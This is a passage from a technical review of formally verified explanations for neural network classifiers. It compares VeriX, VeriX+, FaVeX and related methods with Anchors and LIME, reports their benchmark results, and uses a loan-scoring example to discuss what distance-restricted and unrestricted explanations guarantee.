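Anchors divides an image into segments and selects some of them as the explanation. LIME gives each segment a score. Wu and colleagues compared both with VeriX on the same data sets.

| Images | Measure | VeriX | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | mean size (pixels) | 180.6 | 494.9 | 432.8 |
| MNIST | mean time | 175 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| MNIST | unchanged in 10 / 1,000 overlays | not tested | 85% / 37% | not tested |
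| GTSRB | mean size (pixels) | 357.0 | 557.7 | 452.9 |
| GTSRB | mean time | 854 s | 26 s | 8 s |
| GTSRB | unchanged in 10 / 1,000 overlays | not tested | 72% / 15% | not tested |

The overlay test used Anchors explanations of 100 images from each data set and combined each explanation with up to 1,000 other images from the same set. An explanation passed only if the prediction never changed. In one case, replacing the background of a "keep right" sign made the network classify it as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

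Testing Anchors this way is reasonable, because its creators also replaced backgrounds to support their claim that an anchor is almost sufficient. But the test is strict. If every explanation held for 99.9% of overlays, only about 37% of explanations would hold for all 1,000, which matches the result for digits. However, 99% would then hold for all of ten overlays, and only 85% did, so some anchors must have been much less reliable.

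Wu and colleagues report 100% for VeriX where the table above has "not tested". Their figure comes from the proofs, which cover changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. An overlay can turn a black pixel white, which is 20 times the limit for digits and 200 times the limit for traffic signs. They didn't test VeriX's explanations with overlays, and many of those explanations might also fail. They also didn't use Marabou to check the anchors inside the ball, as La Malfa and colleagues had done for text. Many anchors might pass that check, since almost 500 of the 784 pixels would be fixed and the rest could change by at most 5%.

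The explanation sizes aren't directly comparable either. VeriX's sizes depend on ε, and for the handwritten 0 above, its explanation would be empty at ε = 1%. Anchors can only add whole segments, so its sizes depend on how it divides the image. LIME's sizes depend on how many of the top-scoring segments are counted. Running VeriX at ε = 100% would have been a fairer comparison with Anchors, because the ε-ball would then contain every overlay.

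The experiment shows that many anchors aren't sufficient when the background can change freely, and that proofs take a lot of computing time. VeriX took 13 times as long as Anchors on digits and 33 times as long on traffic signs.

### What VeriX+ changes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented the successor, VeriX+, and the 2026 version added transformers. *FAME* calls it the state of the art for abductive explanations of neural networks. It differs from VeriX in how it searches:

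- **Order.** As for text, VeriX+ ranks pixels by computed bounds on how far each one could lower the score of the predicted class within the ball. VeriX's replacement test has little to do with ε. For example, deleting a nearly black pixel hardly changes it, so the pixel seems insensitive even if the network reacts strongly when it gets slightly brighter.
- **Batches.** Testing pixels in batches, as for text, gives the same explanation as testing them one by one in the same order. If every pixel can be free, two checks are enough. If none can, their formula gives 1,295 checks for a digit image, against 784 for the simple loop.
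- **Rival classes.** A check on a ten-class network involves up to nine rival classes. VeriX+ starts with the most likely one and stops as soon as it can't rule out a change to that class.
- **QuickXplain.** As an alternative to the batch search, users can choose a version of the QuickXplain algorithm, which adapts the order as it goes. It is usually slower but can give slightly smaller explanations.

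The next table compares VeriX with VeriX+, run with the new order and the batch search. CIFAR-10 is the set of colour photographs mentioned earlier. The averages cover the first 100 test images, except those with an empty explanation.

| Network | ε | Size, VeriX | Size, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92 s | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439 s | 42 s |
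| GTSRB, fully connected | 1% | 529.4 | 333.6 | 615 s | 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438 s | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

On digits, the gain is almost entirely in time, which fell by up to 90%. Wu, Li and colleagues suspect that VeriX's explanations of digits were already close to the smallest possible, but they didn't compute the smallest ones. On traffic signs, the explanations also became about 37% smaller. For one "30 mph" sign, the explanation shrank from 276 pixels, many of them in the background, to 117, mostly on the number. But the explanations for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network still contain more than half of the 1,024 pixels, although each pixel outside the explanation can change by only 1%.

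For a transformer version of TaxiNet, also at 1%, the mean explanation size fell from 150 to 91 pixels and the mean time from 749 to 378 seconds.

A further experiment shows how much of the improvement on colour images comes from the order of the pixels. Wu, Li and colleagues ran Huang and Marques-Silva's version of QuickXplain twice on the convolutional traffic-sign network. The explanations averaged 465 pixels when it went through the pixels in plain sequence and 275 when it used the new order. The method of Izza and colleagues, which uses VeriX's kind of sensitivity order, averaged 479. That method also searches differently, so this isn't a clean test of VeriX's order, but there is little sign that VeriX's order helped on colour images.

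The networks are again small, with 20 neurons in their fully connected hidden layers. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that VeriX+ handles inputs with many features better, but object that it has still not been evaluated on deep architectures.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

Wu, Li and colleagues also found that, on their fully connected digit network, explanations were larger for incorrect predictions, averaging 399 pixels compared with 177 for correct ones. This is probably because many misclassified images are close to the boundary between two classes, so more pixels have to stay fixed to keep the prediction from changing.

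The VeriX paper uses explanation size, together with the network's confidence, to detect incorrect predictions. It takes 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions, trains a simple classifier on 700 of them and tests it on the other 300. The classifier could tell whether a prediction was correct 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Errors are much rarer in normal use. Suppose the detector is right 82% of the time for both correct and incorrect predictions, and the network makes errors on 6% of images, like the paper's digit network. The detector would flag about 220 of 1,000 images, but only about 51 of those would be errors. It would also need an explanation for each image, which takes about half a minute, whereas the confidence score is available immediately.

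Explanation size worked better for detecting unfamiliar images. Wu, Li and colleagues gave a digit network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all in grey and at the same size. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time, and a randomly chosen traffic sign did about 98% of the time. Both figures were better than those for the network's confidence. Photographs and digits are easy to tell apart, though, and a much simpler check, such as counting black pixels, might do as well. Wu, Li and colleagues say they wanted to show a use for explanations, not to beat the best detectors.

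The size of an explanation also depends on how the network was trained. Wu, Li and colleagues trained a second digit network partly on adversarial examples, and its explanations for correct predictions averaged 128 pixels, compared with 177 for the first network. These averages leave out empty explanations, which made up 52% of cases for the second network and 4% for the first. Counting those as zero pixels brings the averages to about 61 and 170. Wu, Li and colleagues interpret the smaller explanations as a sign that the network relies on fewer pixels. A simpler interpretation is that small changes to the image are less likely to alter its predictions, which is the purpose of adversarial training.

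### VeriX+ on tabular data

In 2026, Refaeli and colleagues tested VeriX+ on the Adult data at ε = 0.1, using the same additive network and verifier as for their own method.

| Method | People explained (of 9,769) | Mean explanation size | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | 7,562 | 25.5% of features | 332 s |
| Refaeli and colleagues' own | 9,665 | 25.7% of features | 18 s |

The explanations were about the same size, but VeriX+ ran out of time for more than a fifth of the people. Its averages cover only the cases it solved, which were probably the easier ones. The other method is faster because it uses the network's additive structure, so it can't replace VeriX+ on an ordinary image network.

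Refaeli and colleagues also note that, with the same verifier, the original VeriX is equivalent to their deletion loop that starts with the least sensitive features. On the Adult data, that loop took an average of 38 minutes per person, and its explanations contained 53% of the features on average, though runs that hit the time limit may have inflated that percentage. VeriX+ seems to be a clear improvement even with only 14 features, where testing features in batches helps much less than it does on an image.

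## What is left of the guarantee when the verifier cannot decide?

When the verifier cannot decide a query or runs out of time, the deletion loop keeps the feature it was testing fixed. The final set is still sufficient, so the prediction holds for every allowed change to the free features. But the set may not be minimal, because some features may be in it only because the verifier did not reach an answer.

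### Why the set stays sufficient

The loop frees a feature only after a proof, and each proof covers all the features that are free at that point, varying together. The last successful proof therefore covers the whole final set of free features, regardless of the results of the other queries. Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout as a counterexample and prove that the result is always a sufficient set. Wu and colleagues prove that VeriX's explanations are also sufficient without a complete verifier, which is needed only for minimality.

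The three-feature classifier shows how a timeout can lead to an explanation that is not minimal. Under the maximum norm with ε = 0.6, the loop normally fixes x₁ because of a counterexample, frees x₂ and x₃, and returns {x₁}. If the verifier times out on x₂, the loop fixes x₂, frees x₃ and returns {x₁, x₂}, which is sufficient but contains the superfluous feature x₂.

A timeout can also be harmless. At ε = 0.45, the loop normally frees x₁ first and ends with {x₂, x₃}. If the verifier runs out of time on x₁, the loop fixes x₁ and then has enough margin to free x₂ and x₃. It returns {x₁}, which is minimal and smaller than the usual result, although the run does not prove that x₁ is needed.

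A feature can therefore be in an explanation either because the verifier found a counterexample or because it ran out of time. If it found a counterexample, the feature cannot be dropped from the final set, even if other queries time out, because dropping it would allow that counterexample again.

This limits how far the explanation can be from minimal. If 40 of its features have a counterexample and 10 are undecided, only those 10 can be superfluous, so any minimal explanation inside it has between 40 and 50 features. A stronger verifier would only have to recheck those 10.

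### How much larger the explanations get

Wu and colleagues ran VeriX once with Marabou's full search and once with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that is sound but not complete. DeepPoly doesn't split the problem into cases, so it either proves that the prediction holds or reaches no conclusion.

| Images | ε | Order | Size, complete | Size, incomplete | Time, complete | Time, incomplete |
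|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | sensitivity | 180.6 | 330.8 | 175 s | 106 s |
| MNIST | 5% | random | 294.2 | 467.4 | 157 s | 100 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | sensitivity | 357.0 | 385.2 | 854 s | 858 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | random | 383.5 | 400.2 | 814 s | 816 s |

For digits in the sensitivity order, replacing the complete verifier with an incomplete one increased the explanation's size by 83%, from 23% of the pixels to 42%, and reduced the time by 39%. The complete verifier with a random order still gave smaller explanations than the incomplete verifier with the sensitivity order. For traffic signs, the incomplete verifier increased the explanation's size by only 8% but saved no time.

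Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to ε, which was ten times smaller for traffic signs than for digits. The tighter bounds in a smaller ball are often enough for a proof, whereas many proofs in the larger ball around a digit required the full search. This explanation is plausible, but the networks and images also differed, and Wu and colleagues didn't test one network at both radii.

The incomplete verifier makes it feasible to explain the decisions of much larger networks. At ε = 3%, VeriX with DeepPoly took about 31 minutes to explain how a network with 50,960 ReLUs classified a digit, and about 2.4 hours to explain how one with 106,416 classified a traffic sign. Wu and colleagues remark that the digit explanations look larger than minimal ones, but they don't report sizes. DeepPoly produces no counterexamples, so any pixel in these explanations could be superfluous.

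### Keeping the undecided features apart

An explanation is more informative if it shows which features have a counterexample and which are undecided. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, present a program called FaVeX that can do this. Besides the standard loop, it offers a version that sorts the features into three classes:

- **Invariant:** the verifier proved that the feature can be free.
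- **Counterexample:** the verifier found an input with a different class.
- **Unknown:** the verifier reached no answer.

The explanation consists of the features for which the verifier found a counterexample and the unknown features, which it could not decide. De Palma and colleagues call it a *verifier-optimal* robust explanation, because it depends on what a particular verifier can decide. With a complete verifier there are no unknown features, and the explanation is subset-minimal in the usual sense.

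While the standard loop holds an undecided feature at its original value in all later queries, the three-class version lets it vary, even though it belongs to the explanation. This enlarges the region to search and makes counterexamples easier to find.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on breast-cancer data with nine features, at ε = 0.6.

| Feature tested | Standard loop | Three-class version |
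|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved, free | proved, invariant |
| 6 | counterexample, fixed | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout, fixed | timeout, unknown |
| 8 | proved, free | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout, fixed | counterexample |
| Explanation | {6, 7, 9} | {6, 8, 9} with counterexamples, {7} unknown |

The two versions give different results for feature 8 because the standard loop lets only features 1 to 5 and 8 vary, while the three-class version also lets feature 7 vary. With feature 7 free, a counterexample exists.

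### What each class guarantees

The invariant features can all vary within ε at the same time without changing the prediction, as long as the other features stay fixed. In the example, {6, 7, 8, 9} is therefore a sufficient set.

For each counterexample feature, there is an input within ε of the original that has a different class. This input can differ from the original only in that feature, the invariant features and the unknown ones. Fixing the other counterexample features alone therefore does not guarantee the class. In the example, this rules out {6, 8}, {6, 9} and {8, 9} as explanations.

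There is no guarantee that the unknown features are needed or that they can be dropped. The verifier couldn't decide whether {6, 8, 9} is sufficient without feature 7. If {6, 8, 9} is sufficient, it is also a minimal explanation, because dropping any of its three features allows a counterexample. Otherwise, feature 7 has to stay fixed too.

A counterexample therefore proves less here than in the standard loop, where setting the tested feature back to its original value restores the class. The unknown features may also have changed in the counterexample, and those changes might alter the class even if the tested feature keeps its original value.

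De Palma and colleagues regard the counterexample features as more important to the decision than the unknown ones. Their example, in which feature 8 ranks above feature 7, is evidence against this ranking. The standard run proved that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, so feature 8 can be left out, but it's an open question whether feature 7 can.

The example also fails a condition in their definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove the prediction after freeing any one more feature along with the invariant ones. In the standard run, the verifier proved the prediction with feature 8 also freed, so the four-feature explanation is not minimal even relative to what this verifier can prove.

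The new version rarely finds another invariant feature after the first unknown one, because every later query includes the region on which the verifier failed, and a proof for the larger region would also cover that one. This matters less if the features most likely to be free come first, as they do in FaVeX's usual order.

### Results with up to 230,000 ReLUs

De Palma and colleagues compared the two versions on convolutional networks, with a 60-second limit per query. They averaged the results over ten images per data set for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

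| Network | Images | ε | Standard: size | Standard: time | Three-class: size | With counterexample | Three-class: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 24,600 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 45 min | 254.7 | 160.3 | 10 min |
| about 24,600 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 2.5 h | 462.1 | 210.4 | 19 min |
| about 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 4.0 h | 456.7 | 207.3 | 74 min |
| about 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 7.1 h | 733.3 | 467.0 | 1.8 h |

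The standard loop found no counterexamples in these runs. Every pixel in its explanations was undecided, so a much smaller set might be enough. The three-class version found counterexamples for between 45% and 64% of the pixels in its explanations, which were less than 3% larger than the standard loop's. It was also three to eight times faster, because finding a counterexample is often much quicker than running out of time.

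The explanations are still large. For the network with 230,000 ReLUs, they contain 58% of a digit's pixels and 72% of a photograph's. For one digit, De Palma and colleagues find that the counterexample pixels alone show a recognisable change into another digit, while the full explanation is too large to be meaningful.

The order in which pixels are tested partly determines how they divide into counterexample and unknown. For the larger network on the photographs, two orders produced explanations of almost the same size, 733 and 729 pixels, but the number of counterexample pixels was 467 with one order and 513 with the other.

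The digit radius of 0.25 is five times the one used for VeriX. The networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2 for digits and 2/255 for photographs, so a radius of 0.05 would probably have left most digit explanations empty.

FaVeX also speeds up the search. It tests features in batches until a single feature fails, then tests them one at a time. It reuses the case splits from the previous query and starts each counterexample search from the result of the last one, changing only the newly added features. On networks with 20 and 100 ReLUs, these changes made the standard loop up to 13 and 16 times faster, respectively, than VeriX+'s batch search with the same verifier. On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the three-class version cut the time by about half for digits and about a fifth for photographs.

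### Freeing many features with one set of bounds

*FAME* (2026) deliberately uses an incomplete verifier, because bound propagation provides more than a yes or no. For each rival class, it gives a linear formula that bounds how far the rival's score can rise relative to the predicted class. Even by this pessimistic estimate, the rival trails by some margin at the explained input. The formula also bounds how much each feature can reduce that margin if it is free. If the combined reduction from a group of features stays within the margin for every rival, the method can free the whole group at once.

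The paper gives an example with three features and two rival classes, whose budgets are 10 and 20.

| Feature | Cost, class 1 (budget 10) | Cost, class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The method picks the feature with the smallest value in the last column, so it frees feature 3 first and then feature 1. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, so the method keeps it fixed.

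Two features can each leave the class unchanged when freed alone but change it when freed together, so separate checks would not justify freeing a group like this. Adding up the features' worst effects accounts for the combination. An exact solver could find the best group, but in a single round it made explanations at most about nine pixels smaller and took roughly ten times as long.

The bounds are loose if every feature can vary at once, so the method first computes them for inputs in which only a limited number of features change. After freeing a group of features, it recomputes the bounds to free more, and repeats this until no more can be freed this way. It then tests the remaining features individually.

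The resulting set is sufficient in the ordinary sense because the bounds are conservative. It is minimal only relative to those bounds. None of the remaining features can be freed individually using them, but tighter bounds might allow it. To make the set truly minimal, a second phase uses adversarial attacks to identify features that must stay fixed, then runs VeriX+ with Marabou on the rest.

The next table compares both stages with VeriX+ on small networks that have 20 ReLUs each. The radius is 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs.

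| Network | VeriX+ alone | Bounds only | Bounds, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 14 s | 225.1 pixels, 9 s | 224.4 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 57 s | 122.1 pixels, 6 s | 113.5 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56 s | 332.7 pixels, 5 s | 332.7 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185 s | 322.4 pixels, 7 s | 322.4 pixels, 138 s |

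The exact phase removed fewer than nine pixels on average from any network's explanations, so the bounds alone gave nearly minimal explanations here. On three of the four networks, the bounds alone gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone. This is possible because the two methods free pixels in different orders.

The fully connected traffic-sign network is an exception to the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations. On this network, a single round of freeing pixels left 243 fixed, whereas repeated rounds left 333, even though they should free at least as many. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

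For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, VeriX+ with Marabou always ran out of time or memory. At ε = 2/255, a single round of the bounds method freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476, leaving 548 fixed, and took about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The paper reports a lower average for the full procedure, 241 freed pixels, even though its final step can only free more. The averages may cover different images. By either average, the explanation contains more than half of the image, and no exact check has shown how many of those pixels are needed.

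*Explaining, Fast and Slow* approximates the network itself. It merges neurons that behave alike, such as sigmoid neurons whose outputs are all close to 1, and accounts for the error by giving each output as a range. If a set is sufficient for this smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the set may still be sufficient for the original, so the method restores some of the neurons and tries again.

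Each larger network gives an explanation contained in the previous one. The last explanation is minimal for the original network if the verifier can decide the final queries. Users can stop earlier and still have a sufficient set.

### The largest networks with minimal explanations

De Palma and colleagues say earlier work on minimal explanations was limited to networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. VeriX's fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons each, are at the upper end of that range. Marabou averaged less than 0.3 seconds per query on these networks at ε = 3%. The inputs were images of digits (784 pixels), traffic signs (1,024) and taxiways (1,458).

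FaVeX probably extends this to 100 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard loop on networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, using ε = 0.2 for digits, 0.1 for traffic signs and 2/255 for photographs. They don't report how many queries were left undecided. A whole explanation took between 14 and 48 seconds on average, which is less than the time limit for one query, so fewer than one query per image timed out on average.

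Minimal explanations are possible for somewhat larger networks if they have very few input features. Huang and Marques-Silva's aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs but only five input features. The loop's explanation is minimal whenever all five queries finish in time, and at both radii they did for most of the inputs.

Explanations guaranteed only to be sufficient have been computed for networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs, about 2,300 times as many as in FaVeX's 100-ReLU networks. The largest network has 17 million parameters and was trained with a method designed to make its robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of that size would probably be harder to explain. De Palma and colleagues note that even this network is small compared with those in many real applications.

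## What does each guarantee certify, and what does it leave open?

An unrestricted explanation certifies that every input with the same values for the fixed features gets the same class. A distance-restricted explanation certifies this only for inputs that also lie within ε of the explained one. If both versions fix the same features, the unrestricted guarantee covers every input that the restricted one does, and usually many more. But the two versions often fix different features, and then each can cover inputs that the other doesn't.

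### Four loan applicants

Suppose a bank scales income, savings and debt from 0 to 1 and grants a loan if

4 × income + savings − 2 × debt ≥ 1

Applicant A has an income of 0.5, savings of 0.25 and debt of 0.45, which gives a score of 1.35. The only unrestricted explanation of this decision is {income, debt}. With those two fixed, the score would still be 1.1 if A had no savings. A low enough income or a high enough debt, however, would lead to a refusal.

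Under the maximum norm with ε = 0.1, the only explanation is {income}. Changes to savings and debt can lower the score by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which leaves 1.05. A change in income could lower it by 0.4, so income has to stay fixed.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Debt | Score | Decision | Covered by {income, debt}, unrestricted | Covered by {income}, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
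| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.35 | granted | yes | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.1 | granted | yes | no |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | refused | no | no |
| D | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.05 | granted | no | yes |

Applicant C has the same income as A but twice the debt. Anyone who took "income" to be the whole reason for A's loan would wrongly expect C to get one too. The unrestricted explanation includes debt, so it prevents this mistake. But only the restricted explanation covers D, whose debt is slightly different from A's.

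A's explanation also holds for B but not for D, although both get the same class as A. {income, debt} is an unrestricted explanation of B's loan too, because whether a set is sufficient depends only on the values of the features in it. D lies inside A's ball, but D's own ball extends beyond it. If D's savings fell by 0.1, the score would be 0.95 and the bank would refuse the loan. At ε = 0.1, D's explanation therefore contains all three features, while A's contains only one.

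This is why Gomes and colleagues describe an unrestricted explanation as a set of attributes that form a rule. For A, the rule is "if income is 0.5 and debt is 0.45, grant the loan." Writing the restricted explanation as a rule requires a condition for every feature: income is 0.5, savings are between 0.15 and 0.35, and debt is between 0.35 and 0.55. The restricted explanation looks shorter only because it leaves the last two conditions unstated.

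### How much of the space a ball covers

With ten free features on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the maximum norm lets each feature move within an interval of at most 0.1. The ball therefore covers at most 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, of the possible completions by volume. The Euclidean ball of the same radius covers at most about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the sum-norm ball at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even with ε = 0.25, when each feature can cover up to half its range, the share is below a thousandth.

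At ε = 0.05, an explanation that leaves about 600 pixels of a digit free covers at most 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the possible completions. But nearly all the others are random noise that no camera or scanner would produce, so the restriction loses less coverage in practice than this fraction suggests. A better measure would be the share of real cases that each guarantee covers.

By that measure, the unrestricted guarantee can be narrow too. It covers infinitely many possible applicants with an income of exactly 0.5 and a debt of exactly 0.45, but the bank may never meet another one. La Malfa and colleagues make a similar point about coverage, the probability that an explanation applies to a randomly changed input. If the changes are continuous, coverage is zero for every explanation except the empty one. Rules apply to other people most easily when the fixed features are categories or whole numbers, because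 people often share those values.

La Malfa and colleagues also prefer short explanations partly because they can generalise to more inputs. This is true when the explanations have the same allowed region, since fixing fewer features can only enlarge the set of inputs covered. But an explanation that is short because its region is small may not cover more inputs. For example, A's restricted explanation is shorter than the unrestricted one but leaves out B.

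### What a restricted explanation doesn't show

Wu and colleagues call the features outside an explanation "irrelevant", but they prove only that changing these features within ε can't change the prediction while the features in the explanation are held fixed. Marques-Silva uses the word more strictly, for a feature that appears in none of the abductive explanations of a prediction. By this definition, a feature missing from one explanation is still relevant if it appears in another.

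Even strict irrelevance depends on the radius. For applicant A, savings are irrelevant at ε = 0.1, where {income} is the only explanation. At ε = 0.12, fixing income alone is no longer enough, and the explanations are {income, savings} and {income, debt}, so savings are relevant. Above ε = 0.175, {income, savings} is no longer sufficient and savings are irrelevant again, although the bank's formula gives them the same weight at every radius.

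The difference matters for detecting bias. Wu and colleagues motivate VeriX with a skin-disease model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions, although patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. They suggest that VeriX could expose such a bias by including skin tone in the explanation. But suppose skin tone is a feature with six levels, coded from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At ε = 0.05, the ball doesn't reach the next level, so VeriX could omit skin tone even if every other level would change the diagnosis. An unrestricted explanation could omit it only if no skin tone changed the diagnosis while the fixed features kept their values.

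An empty explanation proves that the prediction is robust within ε, but the prediction may still depend on some features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with two features and the input (0, 1), where the class changes once x₁ reaches about 0.695. At ε = 0.5 the explanation is empty, and at ε = 0.7 it is {x₁}, which is also the unrestricted explanation. The prediction depends on x₁ in both cases, but the smaller ball doesn't reach the inputs where the class changes. Wu and colleagues therefore advise using a larger ε when an explanation is empty. An unrestricted explanation, by contrast, is empty only if the classifier gives every input the same class.

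A small explanation also doesn't show that the model uses few features, though people may take it that way. If the bank lowered its threshold from 1 to 0.6, A's explanation at ε = 0.1 would shrink from {income} to the empty set, since no change within the ball could bring the score below 0.65. Reducing ε to 0.04 at the original threshold would also empty the explanation. In both cases, the formula would still use the same three features with the same weights.

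### Letting the fixed features move

Both versions hold the fixed features at their exact values. If a patient's blood pressure of 140.0 is part of an explanation, the guarantee no longer applies at 140.1, even though the difference may be only a measurement error. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* uses this example to motivate *δ-robust explanations*, which let each feature in the explanation vary by up to δ while the remaining features take any value.

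*Inflated explanations* are similar but use the widest possible intervals. Marques-Silva illustrates them with a small decision model in which x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0 guarantee the output. The output stays the same if x₃ is 2, so the inflated explanation replaces the second condition with "x₃ is 0 or 2".

| Kind of explanation | Features in the explanation | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | exact value | any value |
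| Distance-restricted | exact value | within ε |
| δ-robust | within δ | any value |
| Inflated | widest interval found | any value |

The algorithm for δ-robust explanations first checks whether the class stays the same when all features vary within δ at once. If it doesn't, no δ-robust explanation exists. If it does, the algorithm runs the deletion loop, letting one feature after another take any value while those still in the explanation vary within δ. When δ is the same for all features, the first check is the check for robustness under the maximum norm, so a δ-robust explanation exists exactly when the distance-restricted explanation at ε = δ is empty.

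For applicant A, a larger tolerance δ makes the explanation longer, until none exists. With δ = 0.01, the explanation is {income, debt}. The worst case is an income of 0.49, a debt of 0.46 and no savings, which still gives a score of 1.04. With δ = 0.04, the explanation must also include savings, because the score could otherwise fall to 0.86. With δ = 0.06, there is no explanation, because even small changes to all three features can lead to a refusal.

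The paper tests this on networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, using Marabou as the verifier and 100 samples from each of five tabular data sets, with features ranging from 0 to 1. It tests no value of δ above 0.09 and reports results only for values at which at least half the samples have an explanation. The times in the table appear to be in seconds.

| Data set | Largest δ reported | Time, δ = 0 | Time, largest δ | Time, inflated |
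|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.08 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 12.11 |
| Glass | 0.03 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 4.59 |
| Leaf | 0.02 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 14.55 |
| Parkinsons | 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 34.90 |
| Wine | 0.09 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 14.96 |

Computing a δ-robust explanation takes only slightly longer than computing an ordinary unrestricted one, which is the case δ = 0. Inflated explanations take 4 to 30 times as long, because the algorithm widens each interval in steps of 0.01 and calls the verifier after every step. Depending on the data set, the δ-robust explanations reach at most 20–50% of the inflated ones' volume. But inflation treats the features one at a time, so widening the first interval can leave too little room to widen later ones. For one glass sample, the interval for potassium couldn't grow at all. The δ-robust explanation of the same sample gave every feature in it a tolerance of 0.09 and covered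 43% of the inflated one's area.

*Group explanations* extend the idea to several similar samples of the same class. The algorithm averages the samples and computes a δ-robust explanation of the average. Each feature's tolerance is δ times its standard deviation within the group, so features that vary more get wider intervals.

The guarantee covers any sample inside these intervals, but according to the paper, it doesn't hold for every member of the group in the experiments. This is unsurprising because the largest δ was 0.18. If a feature follows a normal distribution, only about 14% of samples lie within 0.18 standard deviations of the mean, and to be covered, a sample has to be that close on every feature in the explanation.

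The paper therefore judges group explanations by how well they rank features. It scores each feature by how often it appears in abductive explanations and compares the group's ranking with the rankings for individual members. On the Wine data, the average correlation was 0.82 at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.53 for SHAP. The comparison favours the group method because the reference rankings also come from abductive explanations. The tolerance doesn't seem to help, since the correlation was also 0.82 at δ = 0, where the method just explains the average sample. The group method's clear advantage is that it was about ten times faster than computing explanations for every member, and its running time didn't grow with the size of the group.

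### Choosing ε

The meaning of a radius depends on how the features are scaled. If the bank divides incomes by the highest on record, 200,000, then ε = 0.1 corresponds to 20,000. If a customer with an income of 2 million joins and the bank rescales, the same ε corresponds to 200,000. Standardising the features, as Refaeli and colleagues did, makes ε less sensitive to a single extreme value, but it still treats a tenth of a standard deviation in age as comparable to a tenth of one in cholesterol. This is unnecessary under the maximum norm, because the verifier takes a separate interval for each feature and users could choose a radius for each.

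Discrete features have a minimum useful radius ε. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that if distance is the number of changed features, a radius below 1 allows no change, so every explanation would be empty. If a feature takes evenly spaced values, ε must be at least the step between them. Their 2023 experiments used networks that round pixel values in steps of 0.61 for digits and 0.064 for photographs, so they chose radii of 0.62 and 0.07, just enough for one step.

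Ordinary digital images also have steps, which are 1/255, or about 0.004, for 8 bits per pixel and brightness from 0 to 1. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used a radius of 0.001 for photographs. On that scale, the ball would contain no 8-bit image other than the original. The proof would still be correct, but the other images it covered would be ones that the file format can't store.

The norm determines which kinds of change the ball contains. The maximum norm suits small errors in many readings, such as sensor noise. Counting the changed features suits a few large errors, such as dead pixels or wrong entries on a form. A small ball of either kind around an image of a digit excludes the same image shifted one pixel to the left, because the shift turns many black pixels white and many white ones black.

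A distance-restricted explanation is an odd choice for measurement error, even with the right norm and radius, because the errors also affect the fixed features. A change in the weather, for example, would affect the fixed features in the taxiway pictures. A δ-robust explanation suits this purpose better. To predict decisions about other applicants, people need a ball as wide as the differences between applicants, and a ball that wide may not restrict much.

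Wu and colleagues let the user choose ε. A user who tries several radii and keeps the one with the clearest picture still has a valid proof, but has chosen the radius for readability rather than for the changes the model will face.

### Is the restriction a loss?

La Malfa and colleagues expected unrestricted explanations of text to include every word, and Wu and colleagues add that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. Both groups regard restricting inputs to a ball as the more sensible choice rather than a compromise, and on this view the shorter explanation is a benefit.

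Unrealistic inputs are a good reason to limit the region, but not a reason to choose a ball in particular. Marques-Silva describes work that infers constraints on the inputs from data and computes explanations for only the inputs that satisfy them. This could exclude a retired five-year-old while keeping a real applicant with very different savings. A small ball excludes that applicant and, for images, keeps pictures with faint noise that may never occur.

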